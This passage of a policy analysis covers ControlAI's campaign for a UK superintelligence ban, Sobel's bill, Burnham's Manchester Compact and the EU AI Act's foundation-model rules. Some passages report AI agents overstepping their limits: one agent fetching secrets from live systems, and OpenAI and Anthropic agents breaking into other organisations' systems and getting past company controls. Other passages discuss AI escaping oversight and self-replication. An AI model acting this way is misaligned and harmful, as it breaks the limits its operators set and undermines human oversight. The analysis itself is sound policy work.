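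Miller's company, HelmGuard, monitors its own AI agents, and he describes a case that the clause would miss. One agent tried to fetch secrets from live systems, and the company's defences stopped it. All the unwanted behaviour he describes came 50 to 100 steps into a task, and he is almost certain that nobody would have noticed it without monitoring. Because no incident followed, reporting would be voluntary. He also points out that a business that never monitored its agents might argue that the clause does not apply to it, because it had no oversight to lose. Miller has a commercial interest in the subject, but the gap is real, and near misses were among the things ministers had promised to look at in October.

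By then ministers had more reason to hurry. On 30 November Burnham told MPs that attackers had probably used AI tools against the Department for Work and Pensions, which pays benefits. The National Cyber Security Centre had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks that month than in the previous six months combined, according to Nation.Cymru's *Plaid Cymru MP urges Burnham to push for global AI safeguards*. Peers were due to consider the Commons' latest changes to the bill on 7 December.

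## How has ControlAI recruited parliamentarians, and what has their support achieved?

In late 2024, ControlAI had no contacts in the British Parliament. By 5 May 2026, 125 members of the UK's four legislatures had signed its statement on AI, and the House of Lords had held two debates on losing control of advanced AI. As of summer 2026, ministers had responded politely but made no concessions.

### The plan

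ControlAI's earlier campaigns each had a narrower target, such as deepfakes or the 2023 Bletchley summit. Its present strategy is the Direct Institutional Plan. According to ControlAI's document of the same name, campaigners first design policies against superintelligence and the technologies that lead to it. They then inform every relevant person in the democratic process, including lawmakers, officials and journalists, and ask each to take a public position.

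ControlAI's *Designing the DIP* argues for an alternative to the more common lobbying approach of cultivating a few well-placed people and asking for something modest. It argues that a plan should deal with the whole problem, work better with extra volunteers or money, and strengthen democratic institutions, and that its organisers should be open about what they believe.

*The Spectre Haunting the AI Safety Community*, an essay defending the plan, also argues for telling politicians bluntly about the risk of extinction. Policy groups often soften their message because they assume politicians would reject the strong version. The essay argues that they can't know this until they have tried it, and that practical compromises can wait until then. One reader replied that the jury was "still very much out" on whether this approach achieves more than lobbying for a stronger AI Security Institute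 and better testing.

### From a cold email to a signature

Leticia García Martínez, a policy adviser at ControlAI, has given most of the briefings. According to *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* (García Martínez, 2025), she first looked for parliamentarians with a known interest in AI. This was slow, so she started writing to those with no such interest, and more of them agreed to meet than she had expected. When parliamentarians don't reply, she writes again, and she says nobody has been angry with her for it.

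She offers a 45-minute introduction to a subject that few lawmakers have time to study. She estimates that 80 to 85 per cent of the lawmakers she met were only somewhat familiar with AI, mostly from using ChatGPT for simple tasks. An MP typically has three to five staff, who spend much of their time on constituents' problems. Many peers have fewer, and some have none. Several MPs told her that technology companies often lobbied them about AI's benefits and that it was refreshing to hear about the risks.

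Two ControlAI staff usually attend each meeting. They begin with the 2023 warning about extinction and hand over the list of people who signed it. A lawmaker who has just read the names of Geoffrey Hinton, Sam Altman and Bill Gates is more likely to ask what worries them than to demand that García Martínez prove on the spot that AI could wipe out humanity. García Martínez then explains that developers train AI systems instead of writing them line by line, so even the developers don't fully understand them. She compares AI with bridges and medicines, which have to pass safety checks before the public can use them.

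Some lawmakers suspect that company heads exaggerate the danger to attract investors. García Martínez answers that independent scientists have given the same warning, and so have employees who risked losing millions of dollars in shares by speaking out. One parliamentarian assured her that a company's board would stop it from building anything too dangerous. She responds to such assurances by asking whether boards always prevent harm.

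She also cites a YouGov poll, commissioned by ControlAI, in which 79 per cent of the British public supported a national AI regulator and 87 per cent wanted developers to prove that their systems were safe before release. She omits the question wording and sample size, which an MP would need to judge the percentages. Neither result concerns superintelligence, and a voter can favour safety checks without caring enough to change their vote. The poll is better evidence that an MP would run little risk by supporting AI regulation than that constituents are demanding it.

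At the end of the meeting, the staff ask the lawmaker to sign a statement and to suggest a colleague who might be interested. After one parliamentarian interrupted a briefing to ask what he or she could do, García Martínez began bringing up practical steps earlier. For members who want to do more, ControlAI advises on speeches, amendments and bills.

Members of the public can write to their MP through a form on ControlAI's website. ControlAI's *How to Help* also encourages them to approach officials, through personal contacts if necessary. British subscribers to its mailing list have sent more than 10,000 emails. In an evaluation on the Effective Altruism Forum, lgonza and a co-author estimate that these emails alone won over only five to ten of the 125 signatories. The emails may also have helped indirectly, since an MP who has already heard from constituents is more likely to agree to a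 briefing.

### What does a signature mean?

Signatories of ControlAI's *Campaign Statement* note that Nobel laureates, AI scientists and company heads want the world to treat the risk of extinction from AI as a priority. They praise specialised AI but warn that superintelligent systems "would compromise national and global security". They ask the government to keep its promise of "binding regulation on the most powerful AI systems".

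A signatory therefore accepts that superintelligence would be a security threat and wants Labour to do what its manifesto said. Signatories don't have to believe in the risk of extinction themselves, because the statement's first paragraph only reports other people's views. They don't promise to vote for any particular bill, and the statement doesn't mention a ban.

MPs and their staff who saw a ControlAI draft warned that nobody would sign anything containing the word "extinction". In *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, García Martínez uses this example to argue against giving up a core message too soon. Parliamentarians did sign, which supports her point, although signing a statement that mentions extinction is much easier when Nobel laureates have used the word.

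Others sometimes overstate the signatories' position. Lord Clement-Jones told the Lords that more than 100 parliamentarians backed ControlAI's campaign, then listed its proposals, starting with a ban on deliberately developing superintelligence. A House of Lords Library briefing also mentioned the parliamentary support just before mentioning the proposed ban. Some signatories want a ban, but according to press reports in September 2026, only 70 lawmakers favoured one.

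ControlAI always meant the statement as a first step. García Martínez writes that once lawmakers understood the problem, she could talk to them more directly about prohibition. This is ordinary campaigning, but it is more gradual than the plan's rhetoric about openness suggests. Although ControlAI spoke frankly about extinction from the first meeting, it left its main demand out of the statement lawmakers signed.

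### How many have signed?

By mid-May 2025, García Martínez had briefed just over 70 parliamentarians, and one in three of those she met had signed. ControlAI passed 100 signatories in December 2025 and reached 125 by 5 May 2026. The count was about the same in July. ControlAI says it has briefed over 150 parliamentarians and the prime minister's office.

García Martínez says progress was slow up to the first ten signatures, steady up to 40 or 50, and then faster as supporters introduced their colleagues. In early 2026 she thought the message was spreading "faster and faster", but signatures slowed from seven or eight a month for the first 100 supporters to about five a month for the next 25. By then ControlAI was putting more effort into the case for prohibition, which may explain the slowdown.

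ControlAI's reported total of 125 supporters includes members of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures, who cannot vote at Westminster. Its published list in May 2026 had 120 different names (Kim Johnson MP appeared twice).

| Legislature | Names on the list | Share of members |
|---|---|---|
| House of Commons | 44 | Just under 7 per cent of 650 |
| House of Lords | 44 | Between 5 and 6 per cent of about 800 |
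| Scottish Parliament | 16 | About 12 per cent of 129 |
| Senedd (Wales) | 9 | 15 per cent of 60 |
| Northern Ireland Assembly | 7 | About 8 per cent of 90 |

Scotland and Wales held elections on 7 May, so some of their signatories may since have left office.

About 25 of the 44 MPs belong to Labour, which has some 400 in the Commons. All four Plaid Cymru MPs signed, but only one of about 70 Liberal Democrats did, although that party's spokespeople regularly ask for an AI bill. It takes 100 MPs to stop an opponent from talking out a private member's bill on a Friday, so the 44 would be too few even if they all attended.

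### What happened in Parliament?

PauseAI contributed at least as much as ControlAI to the first of the debates, on 10 December 2025. Iqbal Mohamed, who opened it in Westminster Hall, was not on ControlAI's list of supporters and thanked two PauseAI campaigners for helping him prepare. ControlAI's staff watched from the public gallery, according to the transcript in Parallel Parliament (2025). Mohamed asked for an AI bill and a select committee devoted to AI.

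Other MPs had three minutes each and raised topics ranging from sign-language translation to LinkedIn's treatment of women. Kanishka Narayan replied to many of these points but did not use the word "superintelligence". He said the government did "not speculate on legislation".

ControlAI's role was more obvious in the Lords. Lord Fairfax, a Conservative, opened a debate on 8 January 2026 and thanked ControlAI for helping with his speech (Parallel Parliament, 2026). He wanted the government to recognise superintelligence as an extinction threat, prevent anyone from developing it in Britain, and champion an international ban. Nine of the 12 peers who spoke before the minister were on ControlAI's list in May 2026. Baroness Ritchie said ControlAI's briefings had led her to understand that no technical solution was in sight.

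Lord Leong, replying for the government, said most AI should be regulated where people use it. Clement-Jones asked whether that gave the developers of general AI "a free pass". Leong answered that AI had several layers, from infrastructure to models, and that the government was still working out which to regulate. He personally thought a single AI bill covering everything would be very difficult.

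The debate on 29 January was a harder test, because Lord Hunt, a Labour peer and signatory, asked specifically for an international moratorium on superintelligence. He also thanked ControlAI. Of the ten peers who spoke before the minister, five supported a moratorium or something close to it (Parallel Parliament, 2026). Of the others, Baroness Neville-Jones thought one desirable but impossible while Donald Trump was president, Lord Tarassenko called it unenforceable, and Lord Patel said moratoriums would not work. Lord Markham feared that Britain would restrict itself while North Korea carried on, and Lord Stevenson hoped the government had no plan to suppress superintelligence.

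All four ControlAI signatories who spoke supported Hunt, but several well-informed peers who shared ControlAI's fears rejected its remedy. Tarassenko, for example, wanted ministers to consider compulsory testing by the AI Security Institute. Baroness Lloyd, the minister, praised the institute and described Britain's work with other countries, but did not say whether the government would seek a moratorium.

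Questions to ministers produced similar answers. On 3 February Luciana Berger asked when the government expected superintelligence. Leong replied that some experts believed AI could exceed human capabilities by 2030, with significant effects on the economy and national security, according to Parallel Parliament (2026). But he promised only to "legislate where necessary". Viscount Colville, another signatory, asked about copying a Californian law that requires developers to report on catastrophic risks before releasing a model. In reply, Leong talked about training people in AI skills and supporting small businesses. In May Narayan was still giving the Commons much the same answers, according to Hansard.

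Alex Sobel has done more than any other signatory. Five days after the Westminster Hall debate, he published a LabourList article calling for regulation of superintelligence. His "kill switch" clause, proposed on 18 March 2026, would also have made the technology secretary report on the possible causes of AI emergencies, including the development of superintelligence. In September he introduced ControlAI's bill, and the human rights committee he chairs backed a ban. Nobody can say how much of this he would have done without ControlAI, but his support has probably helped the campaign more than dozens of signatures from members who did nothing further.

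### How does the campaign compare with others?

In May 2026, Lgonza and a co-author published an evaluation of ControlAI on the Effective Altruism Forum, a site about how to do the most good. They concluded that giving ControlAI more money would be among the most cost-effective ways to reduce the risk of extinction from superintelligence. Both belong to Torchbearer Community, a volunteer group that works with ControlAI and that some ControlAI staff helped to found. ControlAI also commented on a draft of the evaluation. The evaluators disclose all this.

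One analysis compared ControlAI with eight other British campaigns that had asked for public endorsements. It estimated how many supporters each campaign gained in a year and how many of its staff worked on Parliament. It also listed possible starting advantages, such as insider founders, celebrity backing or the support of an established organisation. ControlAI was the only campaign with none of them.

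The table uses their figures for the three most useful comparisons. The People's Pledge campaigned for a referendum on leaving the EU, Zero Hour for a climate and nature bill, and Friends of the Earth's Big Ask for what became the Climate Change Act 2008. The second row and the ranges in the last column are recalculated from the same figures.

| Campaign | Supporters | Per year | Parliamentary staff | Per staff member per year |
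|---|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI, all legislatures | 125 in 16 months | 94 | About 3 | 31 |
| ControlAI, Westminster only | 93 in 16 months | 70 | About 3 | 23 |
| People's Pledge (2011) | 87 MPs in 12 months | 87 | 3–5 | 17–29 |
| Zero Hour (from 2020) | 246 MPs and peers in 5½ years | 45 | 1–2 | 22–45 |
| Big Ask (2005) | 412 MPs in 3½ years | 118 | 10–20 | 6–12 |

The evaluators rank ControlAI among the fastest and most efficient of the nine. Its lead depends partly on counting the devolved legislatures, which the figures for the other three campaigns leave out. At Westminster alone, it recruited more slowly than the People's Pledge and was about as efficient as Zero Hour. ControlAI signed up about 7 per cent of all parliamentarians, not the 8.9 per cent that lgonza reports. lgonza's calculation includes devolved signatories but apparently leaves the other devolved members out of the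 total.

The evaluators calculate ControlAI's recruitment rate from December 2024, but García Martínez says she began briefing parliamentarians and asking for signatures in September 2024. Counting from September would reduce the rate from 94 supporters a year to about 75.

This is still a good record for three people. The evaluators chose well-known campaigns that had gone fairly well. Boris Johnson signed the People's Pledge within ten days of its launch, and a poll had already found that 61 per cent of the public favoured a referendum. ControlAI, by contrast, was asking lawmakers to endorse a warning that many of them had never heard.

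The evaluation attributes most of the signatures to the briefings. About 48.5 per cent of the lawmakers who had not signed before a meeting did so afterwards. ControlAI had held just over 160 meetings, so the meetings would account for around 80 of the 125 signatures. The remaining 45 or so lawmakers must have signed by email or before their briefing began. Some probably followed colleagues who had already signed, as García Martínez suggests.

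Signatures are also a poor predictor of whether a campaign will change the law, as the evaluators acknowledge. Zero Hour had almost twice as many supporters as ControlAI but had not got its bill passed. The Big Ask succeeded with the signatures of 64 per cent of MPs, letters from about 200,000 people, and a coalition of more than 100 organisations. ControlAI does not yet have support on that scale, although it has begun to set up local groups.

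The evaluation's most worrying finding for ControlAI is that industry has far more contact with ministers. Between October 2024 and December 2025, companies and other supporters of the industry had at least 530 recorded meetings with ministers about AI, while ControlAI had about one. In the technology department, industry voices outnumbered all others by 8.7 to 1, close to the imbalance in the Commission's AI meetings in 2023. ControlAI has concentrated on backbenchers and peers, who are easier to meet, but ministers decide whether there will be a government bill.

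### Canada and Germany

ControlAI has tried the same method abroad. In Canada, one employee met about 100 lawmakers in nine months, and several parliamentary hearings on superintelligence followed.

The German version of ControlAI's *Campaign Statement* goes further than the British one by calling for an international agreement to prohibit superintelligence. In April 2026 it had one named supporter, Matthias David Mieves, and called on Canada rather than Germany to negotiate the agreement, presumably because someone had copied the Canadian text without changing the country's name.

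## Would a UK ban on superintelligence work, and how has the government answered?

Lawmakers could sign ControlAI's statement without supporting a ban. The bill that Alex Sobel introduced on 8 September 2026 would ban the development of superintelligence in Britain and make it a crime with a maximum sentence of life imprisonment. It could have very little effect on a laboratory in California, and the government declined to support it. Twelve weeks later, Andy Burnham took up another of the campaigners' requests, that Britain use its G20 presidency to seek an international agreement on AI. The agreement he proposed does not include a ban.

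### What the bill would do

ControlAI's *UK ASI Draft Bill* credits Daniel Greenberg, a parliamentary lawyer, with helping to write it, and describes a British ban as a first step towards an international one. Sobel introduced the bill under the Ten Minute Rule. Out-Law reported that he told MPs a superintelligence would be "a rogue power stationed inside our data centres, under no one's command".

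The draft defines a superintelligence as a system that could seriously damage national security because it can "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the armed forces, government, intelligence services or police. It would be an offence to deliberately develop such a system, recklessly risk developing one, or deploy or operate one. A company could be fined up to £18 million or 10 per cent of its worldwide turnover, whichever was greater, the same maximum as in the Online Safety Act. The court would normally have to order that the model, its training data and any specialised hardware be destroyed.

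A developer accused of deliberately developing superintelligence could not defend itself by citing a voluntary code, such as the safety frameworks that companies promised at Seoul.

By the time anyone could prove that a system met this definition, it might be too late to prosecute. Much of ControlAI's draft therefore deals with "precursors", the things a developer would probably need or build on the way to such a system. The home secretary would run the scheme and could add to the list of precursors by regulation.

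| Precursor | What it covers at first | What would happen |
|---|---|---|
| Resources | Computing power designed for AI | Large suppliers would record who uses it, how much and, where known, for what. Any supplier would have to report a suspected offence |
| Skills | Hacking, manipulating people into serious harm, acquiring money, and developing dangerous technologies such as biological weapons, all with little or no human direction | Developers would have to take precautions against significant improvement, for example by filtering training data |
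| Accelerants | AI that does much of the work of AI research and sets its own aims or methods without human approval at each stage | A ban, with the same penalties as for superintelligence |

The rules on computing power resemble those that require banks to watch for money laundering. Inspectors could also enter a company's premises and test a model without letting its developer observe. This would give the state some of the compulsory access that the AI Security Institute lacks, but only to enforce this law.

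Ministers would also have to seek a worldwide ban. They would have to convene or co-convene a ministerial meeting on superintelligence every six months, rehearse emergency plans, and report to Parliament each year on their negotiations. Parliament can require a minister to seek an agreement, but other countries could still refuse. A court could easily check whether the minister had made the annual report, but would be very reluctant to rule on whether the minister had negotiated hard enough.

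### Testing the definition

The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July are a good present-day test of the draft. They count as an AI system under it because they adapted their behaviour in ways their developers had not fully specified. But they got past the controls of OpenAI and Hugging Face, private companies that are not on the draft's list of human authorities, and the attack did not disable the police or the armed forces.

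So the agents were probably not a superintelligence in the bill's sense. This is uncertain because the definition depends on what a system *can* do, and agents that can break into one well-defended company might also be able to break into a ministry. Someone would have to test them against realistic copies of government networks to find out.

The precursor rules are much clearer about these agents. The agents gained unauthorised access to another company's systems with no meaningful human direction, and the draft describes the hacking skill in almost the same words. If a British developer had trained them to become significantly better at this, it could have committed an offence without building anything close to a superintelligence.

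A system would clearly meet the definition if it could copy itself onto rented servers in a dozen countries, disable the command networks of the police and the army, and keep them down for weeks whatever its owner told it. This ability would be hard to prove because no responsible person would let the system demonstrate it. A prosecutor would have to rely on simulations and expert witnesses. If the developer had never discovered what its system could do, the case would depend on whether the developer had been reckless.

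### A resignation, a letter and a refusal

The bill reached the Commons after a summer in which OpenAI's and Anthropic's AI agents broke into other organisations' systems. In the same week, Jacob Coxon left Anthropic, warning that the technology's developers think it "could kill us all by the end of the decade".

On 11 September more than 70 MPs and peers, about one in 20 members of the two Houses, wrote to Burnham. They asked him to support the bill and to use the G20 presidency to pursue an international agreement, beginning with "a coalition of the willing", according to Stan (2026), in *More than 70 UK lawmakers ask Burnham to back a superintelligence ban*. The signatories included 15 former ministers and Robin Butler, a former head of the civil service. Arlene Foster, a former first minister of Northern Ireland, the Labour left-winger John McDonnell and the former Conservative minister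 Zac Goldsmith also signed.

In *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, Andrea Miotti presents the letter as part of the reaction to Coxon, noting that it came three days after his warning. Three days is very little time to collect 70 parliamentary signatures, so the organisers had probably started earlier. The resignation more likely helped them get publicity.

On 8 September, before Sobel had presented his bill, officials indicated that a ban was not the "right approach" and that they were exploring narrower measures on risks to national security (Figueiredo, 2026, *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*). The AI clause that ministers added to the cyber bill in October fits that description. In a written answer in December 2025, the minister Kanishka Narayan had acknowledged "considerable debate and uncertainty" about superintelligence but said that the possibility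 of its development "must be taken seriously" (Hansard).

The Commons listed Sobel's bill for second reading on Friday 13 November. A listing does not guarantee a debate, and the outcome that day is unconfirmed. In its statement of 1 December, 10 Downing Street promised to pass the cyber bill but did not mention Sobel's.

### Does one country's ban matter?

Most of the leading developers train their models outside Britain, and the draft would not make that a crime. An offence requires a substantial part of the technical, computational, operational or organisational steps to take place in the UK, so OpenAI could train a superintelligence in Texas without breaking this law.

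Google DeepMind is a harder case because its headquarters are in London. If researchers there designed a system that was trained in an American data centre, a court would have to decide whether the London share of the work was "substantial". The company could reduce its legal risk by moving the researchers abroad. Britain would then lose the jobs, the tax revenue and its power to inspect the work, without making the world any safer.

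The government made a similar argument against the proposed shutdown power. According to Mondaq (2026), the Cabinet Office told the BBC that Britain could not "simply turn AI off" and that blocking access would not stop people from developing or misusing systems elsewhere. In the Lords in January, some peers who shared ControlAI's fears had raised the same problem with a moratorium.

Miotti accepts that superintelligence built anywhere would threaten every country, but sees this as a reason for a group of strong countries to ban it at home and then prevent anyone else from building it. They would negotiate agreements country by country rather than create a global regulator, deter countries that refused, and check compliance through the West's control over the chips needed to train frontier models.

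This plan is coherent for the United States, but less so for Britain, which controls little of the chip supply. The United States has the most leverage, but President Donald Trump opposes the plan. He wrote in September that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president, according to the Associated Press.

Supporters of a ban have allies in the US Congress. The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* reports that Bernie Sanders in the Senate and Greg Casar in the House introduced bills later in September that would ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new federal department had set safety rules. Out-Law described the Sanders proposal as unlikely to win much support because it conflicts with the policy of the Trump administration and the Republican majority.

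A British ban could still have some diplomatic value. Britain would look more serious when asking other governments to prohibit superintelligence if it had already done so itself, and a working law would give negotiators tested wording. But other governments may notice that Britain has much less to give up than the United States or China. The bill would not prevent superintelligence by itself, so the strongest case for it is its duty to negotiate and its controls on the computing power and research Britain does have.

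### Is the definition good enough for criminal law?

People facing life in prison are entitled to know in advance what the law forbids, but the draft leaves this unclear. Its weakest word is "circumvent", since ordinary criminals routinely circumvent the police. The scope of the offence therefore depends almost entirely on the requirement of serious damage to national security, which the draft does not explain.

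The cyber attack that forced the Department for Work and Pensions to take services offline in November shows how broadly the definition could be read if taken literally. Burnham believed that the attackers had used AI tools. A tool that helps people knock a department offline arguably renders part of the government "ineffective". The definition does not require the system to act alone, although the list of precursor skills does. A prosecutor could argue that a very good hacking assistant was a superintelligence. A judge would probably reject this, if only because of what the word normally means, but a developer's lawyers would worry about it.

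In March, ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* had defined superintelligence more tightly, as AI that can "autonomously compromise national security, escape human oversight, and upend international stability". A system had to be able to do all three, and the word "autonomously" would have excluded the hacking assistant. The campaign's use of two definitions within six months supports the objection, although campaigners often revise their drafts and this fault looks easy to fix.

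The main alternative is a threshold based on the number of operations used to train a system. The American House bill would apply its pause to systems trained with at least 10²⁵ operations, the same figure that the EU's AI Act uses, with an annual review. A developer can calculate this number before training starts but can't be sure of a system's effects until afterwards. However, as training methods improve, a dangerous system might fall below the threshold while harmless ones exceed it. The American bill's ban on superintelligence instead covers AI that surpasses humans in most fields or can take actions capable of destroying or disempowering humanity, a definition at least as hard to apply as the British wording.

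The precursor rules would give developers more practical guidance, but precursor skills overlap with ordinary ones. A model that gets better at writing and repairing software usually gets better at attacking it too. Under the draft, a significant improvement in a precursor skill would create a presumption that the developer had run a substantial risk. A court would still have to find that a reasonable person with the same knowledge would have acted differently, so an unexpected improvement would not be a crime by itself. Still, an ordinary coding company would need legal advice before training a much stronger model.

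Defensive work could face the same difficulty. The draft binds the government as well as private companies, and it contains no general exemption for security research. Officials who improved a model's ability to find security flaws in hospital networks might need to show that they had not made it significantly better at hacking on its own.

The home secretary would set many of the details through regulations. Most of these would take effect unless Parliament objected, including those setting precautions that it would be an offence to breach. Before setting a precaution, the home secretary would have to publish the threats it addressed and the evidence for it, and would then have to review that assessment at least every six months. The draft also cites the wrong subsection when it sets the penalty for breaching the precautions, an error that a committee would be expected to catch if the bill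 reached that stage.

### Investment, copyright and computing power

A ban could also drive away investment in AI that has nothing to do with superintelligence. Miotti replies that the campaign supports AI for science, defence and economic growth. The draft would also require ministers to keep the burden on each developer proportionate to the risk.

A company considering a large research laboratory in Britain would still have reason to hesitate, because its directors and engineers could be personally liable. To escape conviction, an individual would have to show that they had not intended to take part, could not reasonably have known that they were taking part, and had taken all reasonable steps to avoid it. Few engineers would accept that risk if the same employer offered them a job in another country. Any estimate of how much investment would leave is guesswork until ministers write the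 regulations, but most of the loss would be in frontier research, which the bill is meant to restrict.

Narayan has also argued that copyright law and scarce computing power already prevent such development in Britain. If so, the investment objection is much weaker, since a ban would drive away only work that nobody could do there anyway.

The argument is also weak on its own terms, because ministers can't reasonably rely on copyright and scarce computing power as safeguards when their own policies would weaken both. Copyright is meant to protect authors and publishers, who can license their work to any developer willing to pay, however dangerous its model. A developer can also train on material it owns, or train abroad. Ministers had proposed to relax copyright for developers. Scarce computing power is a real obstacle for now, but the AI Opportunities Action Plan is partly a government programme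 to build more.

### The institute's letter and the Manchester Compact

Ben Lake, the Plaid Cymru MP who wants a worldwide ban, raised the issue again in a Commons debate on 19 November. Burnham intervened 11 days later at the Liaison Committee, which is made up of the select committee chairs.

Burnham based his warning on a four-page letter dated 29 November from the AI Security Institute's directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, and asked them to publish it (*Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, AI Security Institute, 2026). According to *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026), they told him that nobody yet knows how to make sure a model always does what its developers want.

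They were particularly concerned about companies using AI to build the next generation of AI. OpenAI had valued its use of research agents in September at about twice its researchers' pay, excluding shares. Anthropic had reported that AI led 26 per cent of its AI research and development. If such agents worked in Britain without human approval at each stage, Sobel's ban on accelerants might already apply to them.

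According to Head Topics' *UK PM Burnham warns AI could outpace human control*, Burnham read out the institute's conclusion that AI could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control it, though its directors remained "highly uncertain". He said he did not want to be alarmist, but called the prospect of AI improving itself without human direction a dangerous tipping point.

His proposed Manchester Compact rests on four guardrails:

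- People can make AI do what they want, tell when it is going wrong, and step in.
- Developers are open about the risks they know of and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- AI benefits the public, for example in science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of people who would misuse it.

If no known method ensures that a model does what its developers intend, no frontier company can fully meet the first of these today. Making it a legal condition for training a more powerful model could have nearly the same effect as the pause that PauseAI wants. But Burnham presented it as an aim for governments to agree on, and 10 Downing Street set no penalty or deadline for companies.

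| What campaigners asked for | What Burnham offered |
|---|---|
| Government support for Sobel's bill | No mention of the bill |
| A criminal ban on developing superintelligence in Britain | A principle that humans must always keep control of AI |
| Monitoring of computing power and limits on dangerous skills | A request for companies to be transparent, and help from the AI Security Institute with evaluation |
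| A coalition of countries to seek a worldwide ban | An agreement on the four guardrails for G20 leaders to sign, and access to the institute's expertise for other countries |
| Treatment of superintelligence as a national security priority | A warning about self-improving AI, and a Cabinet committee that he will chair |

Burnham's committee is meant both to make the most of AI's opportunities and to manage it safely, so its members will face the same conflict that has delayed a British AI bill since 2024. The institute was to publish proposed international standards before the G20 meeting in Miami. G20 leaders will not meet in Manchester until 27–28 November 2027, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*. Burnham conceded that the world could not wait that long to act. G20 leaders work by consensus and cannot make binding law,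 so a compact that included the United States would need either a change in the US government's position or very weak wording.

### Why did Burnham move?

Before Burnham announced this use of the G20, the campaigners had asked for it in the September letter, and Sobel had argued in PoliticsHome that AI safety had to be part of the British presidency. ControlAI had also briefed the prime minister's office. The campaigners may have helped bring the idea to his attention. But Britain was going to hold the presidency anyway, and having started the AI summits, it could easily have thought of including AI without being asked.

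In their statement, Burnham and his office instead credited the AI Security Institute and conversations with the heads of AI companies, and did not mention ControlAI, Sobel or the letter. Burnham had spoken to Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind two days before his committee appearance. Politicians don't always acknowledge lobbyists, so leaving them out of a press release is weak evidence that they had no influence.

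The timing fits the attack on the Department for Work and Pensions better than the September campaign. The attack had disrupted a public service the week before, and reports of AI-assisted attacks had risen sharply that month. Burnham told MPs it was unbelievable how quickly AI had grown as an issue since he took office in July. That growth had many causes, including the summer's incidents, Coxon's resignation and the companies' own warnings. Campaigners had worked hard to make sure MPs heard about all of them.

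ControlAI had less influence on the content of the guardrails. Independent evaluation and openness about risks were already familiar from the institute's work, and Amodei had called for risk assessments, audits and outside evaluators in an essay that same month. All these measures assume that companies will keep building more powerful systems.

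## How did rules for foundation models survive in the EU AI Act?

The AI Act's rules for foundation models nearly disappeared in November 2023, when the EU's three largest countries proposed that developers regulate themselves. The rules survived largely because negotiators made them lighter, reserving the most demanding duties for models trained with more computing power than any European company was known to have used.

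### A law about uses

The Commission's proposal of April 2021 sorted AI systems by their purpose. It would have banned a few uses, such as social scoring by public authorities, and set strict requirements for "high-risk" ones, such as ranking job applicants. A company that sold software for recruiters would have had to manage its risks, check its data and keep records, while one that sold a general-purpose language model would have had almost no obligations, even if many of its customers were recruiters.

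EU product law already used the idea of an "intended purpose", which suits a medical device much better than a chatbot. *General Purpose AI systems in the AI Act* (Boine and Rolnick, 2023) compares applying it to general-purpose AI with fitting a square peg into a round hole.

Slovenia, which chaired the Council in late 2021, added general-purpose AI to the draft Act through a new Article 52a, which mostly protected developers. A company would not fall under the Act just for offering a general-purpose system, and a customer who used the system for a regulated purpose would become responsible for compliance.

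In May 2022, the Future of Life Institute's *General Purpose AI and the AI Act* proposed replacement articles that would make developers look for foreseeable misuse, keep checking for new risks and register their systems. An independent organisation that checks products against EU law, known as a "notified body", would also have to take part in assessing each system before it went on sale. The German MEP Axel Voss had already put a version of the institute's definition into a draft opinion.

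The Future of Life Institute worries mainly about human extinction, but here it argued about costs. It said that if the law ignored developers, small European businesses would be responsible for making mostly American models comply, which they had no means of doing. This was a sensible argument to make to legislators who cared about competitiveness. However, the proposal was very broad. It defined a general-purpose system by its ability to do several tasks, and its examples included BERT, a language model from 2018 that was small even then. Digital-rights groups took the same side. Open Future's *Future of Life Institute open letter for the inclusion of GPAI* (2022) reports that ten organisations, including EDRi and Access Now, asked that October for developers and users to share responsibility according to their control and resources.

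### What did OpenAI ask for?

OpenAI lobbied in the opposite direction. Perrigo (2023), in *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation*, used documents from freedom of information requests to reconstruct what the company told officials in 2022. Three of its staff met the Commission in June, worried that the Act would treat all general-purpose systems as high-risk. In September the company argued in a seven-page paper sent to officials that GPT-3, the language model that preceded ChatGPT, was "not a high-risk system" by itself, though customers could use it in high-risk ways. Microsoft and Google also wanted the strictest duties to fall on whoever chose a high-risk use.

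In its paper, OpenAI objected to an amendment that would have made a system high-risk if it produced text or images that people could mistake for human work. The company also asked for exceptions for modest uses in sensitive fields, such as drafting a job description or writing exam questions for a teacher to check. Parliament left the amendment out of its June 2023 text, and legislators added an exemption for systems that merely assist a human decision. Sarah Chander of EDRi told Perrigo that OpenAI got what it asked for.

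The documents are good evidence of what OpenAI wanted, but weaker evidence that it changed the law, because larger companies were asking for much the same thing. They also show a gap between the company's public and private positions. Sam Altman, its chief executive, spent the spring of 2023 calling for AI regulation around the world. In May he said OpenAI might leave Europe if it could not comply with the Act, then withdrew the threat within days.

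### ChatGPT and the Parliament's article

The Council agreed its position on 6 December 2022, six days after ChatGPT was released. General-purpose systems that customers might use for high-risk purposes would have to meet the high-risk requirements, but only after the Commission had adapted those requirements in separate legislation. A developer could avoid them by ruling out all high-risk uses in its instructions, provided it did so in good faith.

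MEPs were still working on their version of the AI Act when ChatGPT came out, so they had time to react to it. They adopted their version on 14 June 2023 by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions. Its Article 28b covered foundation models regardless of how they were used. Developers would have to identify and reduce foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment and democracy, and document the risks they could not remove. They would also have to test each model throughout its development, with independent experts involved, and register it in an EU database. Developers of generative models would have to guard against illegal output and publish a summary of the copyrighted material they had trained on.

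OpenAI told Perrigo that it supported a separate category for foundation models. The new duties were fewer than those for high-risk systems, but unlike the high-risk rules, they applied directly to the developer.

Article 28b applied the same rules to a model from Google and one from a university spin-off. Stability AI's *Grassroots innovation in open models suggested amendments to the AI Act* criticized this "one size fits all" approach. The company, which released image generators that anyone could download, pointed out that MEPs had praised open-source AI in the introductory recitals but left models out of the exemption in the binding text.

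### November 2023

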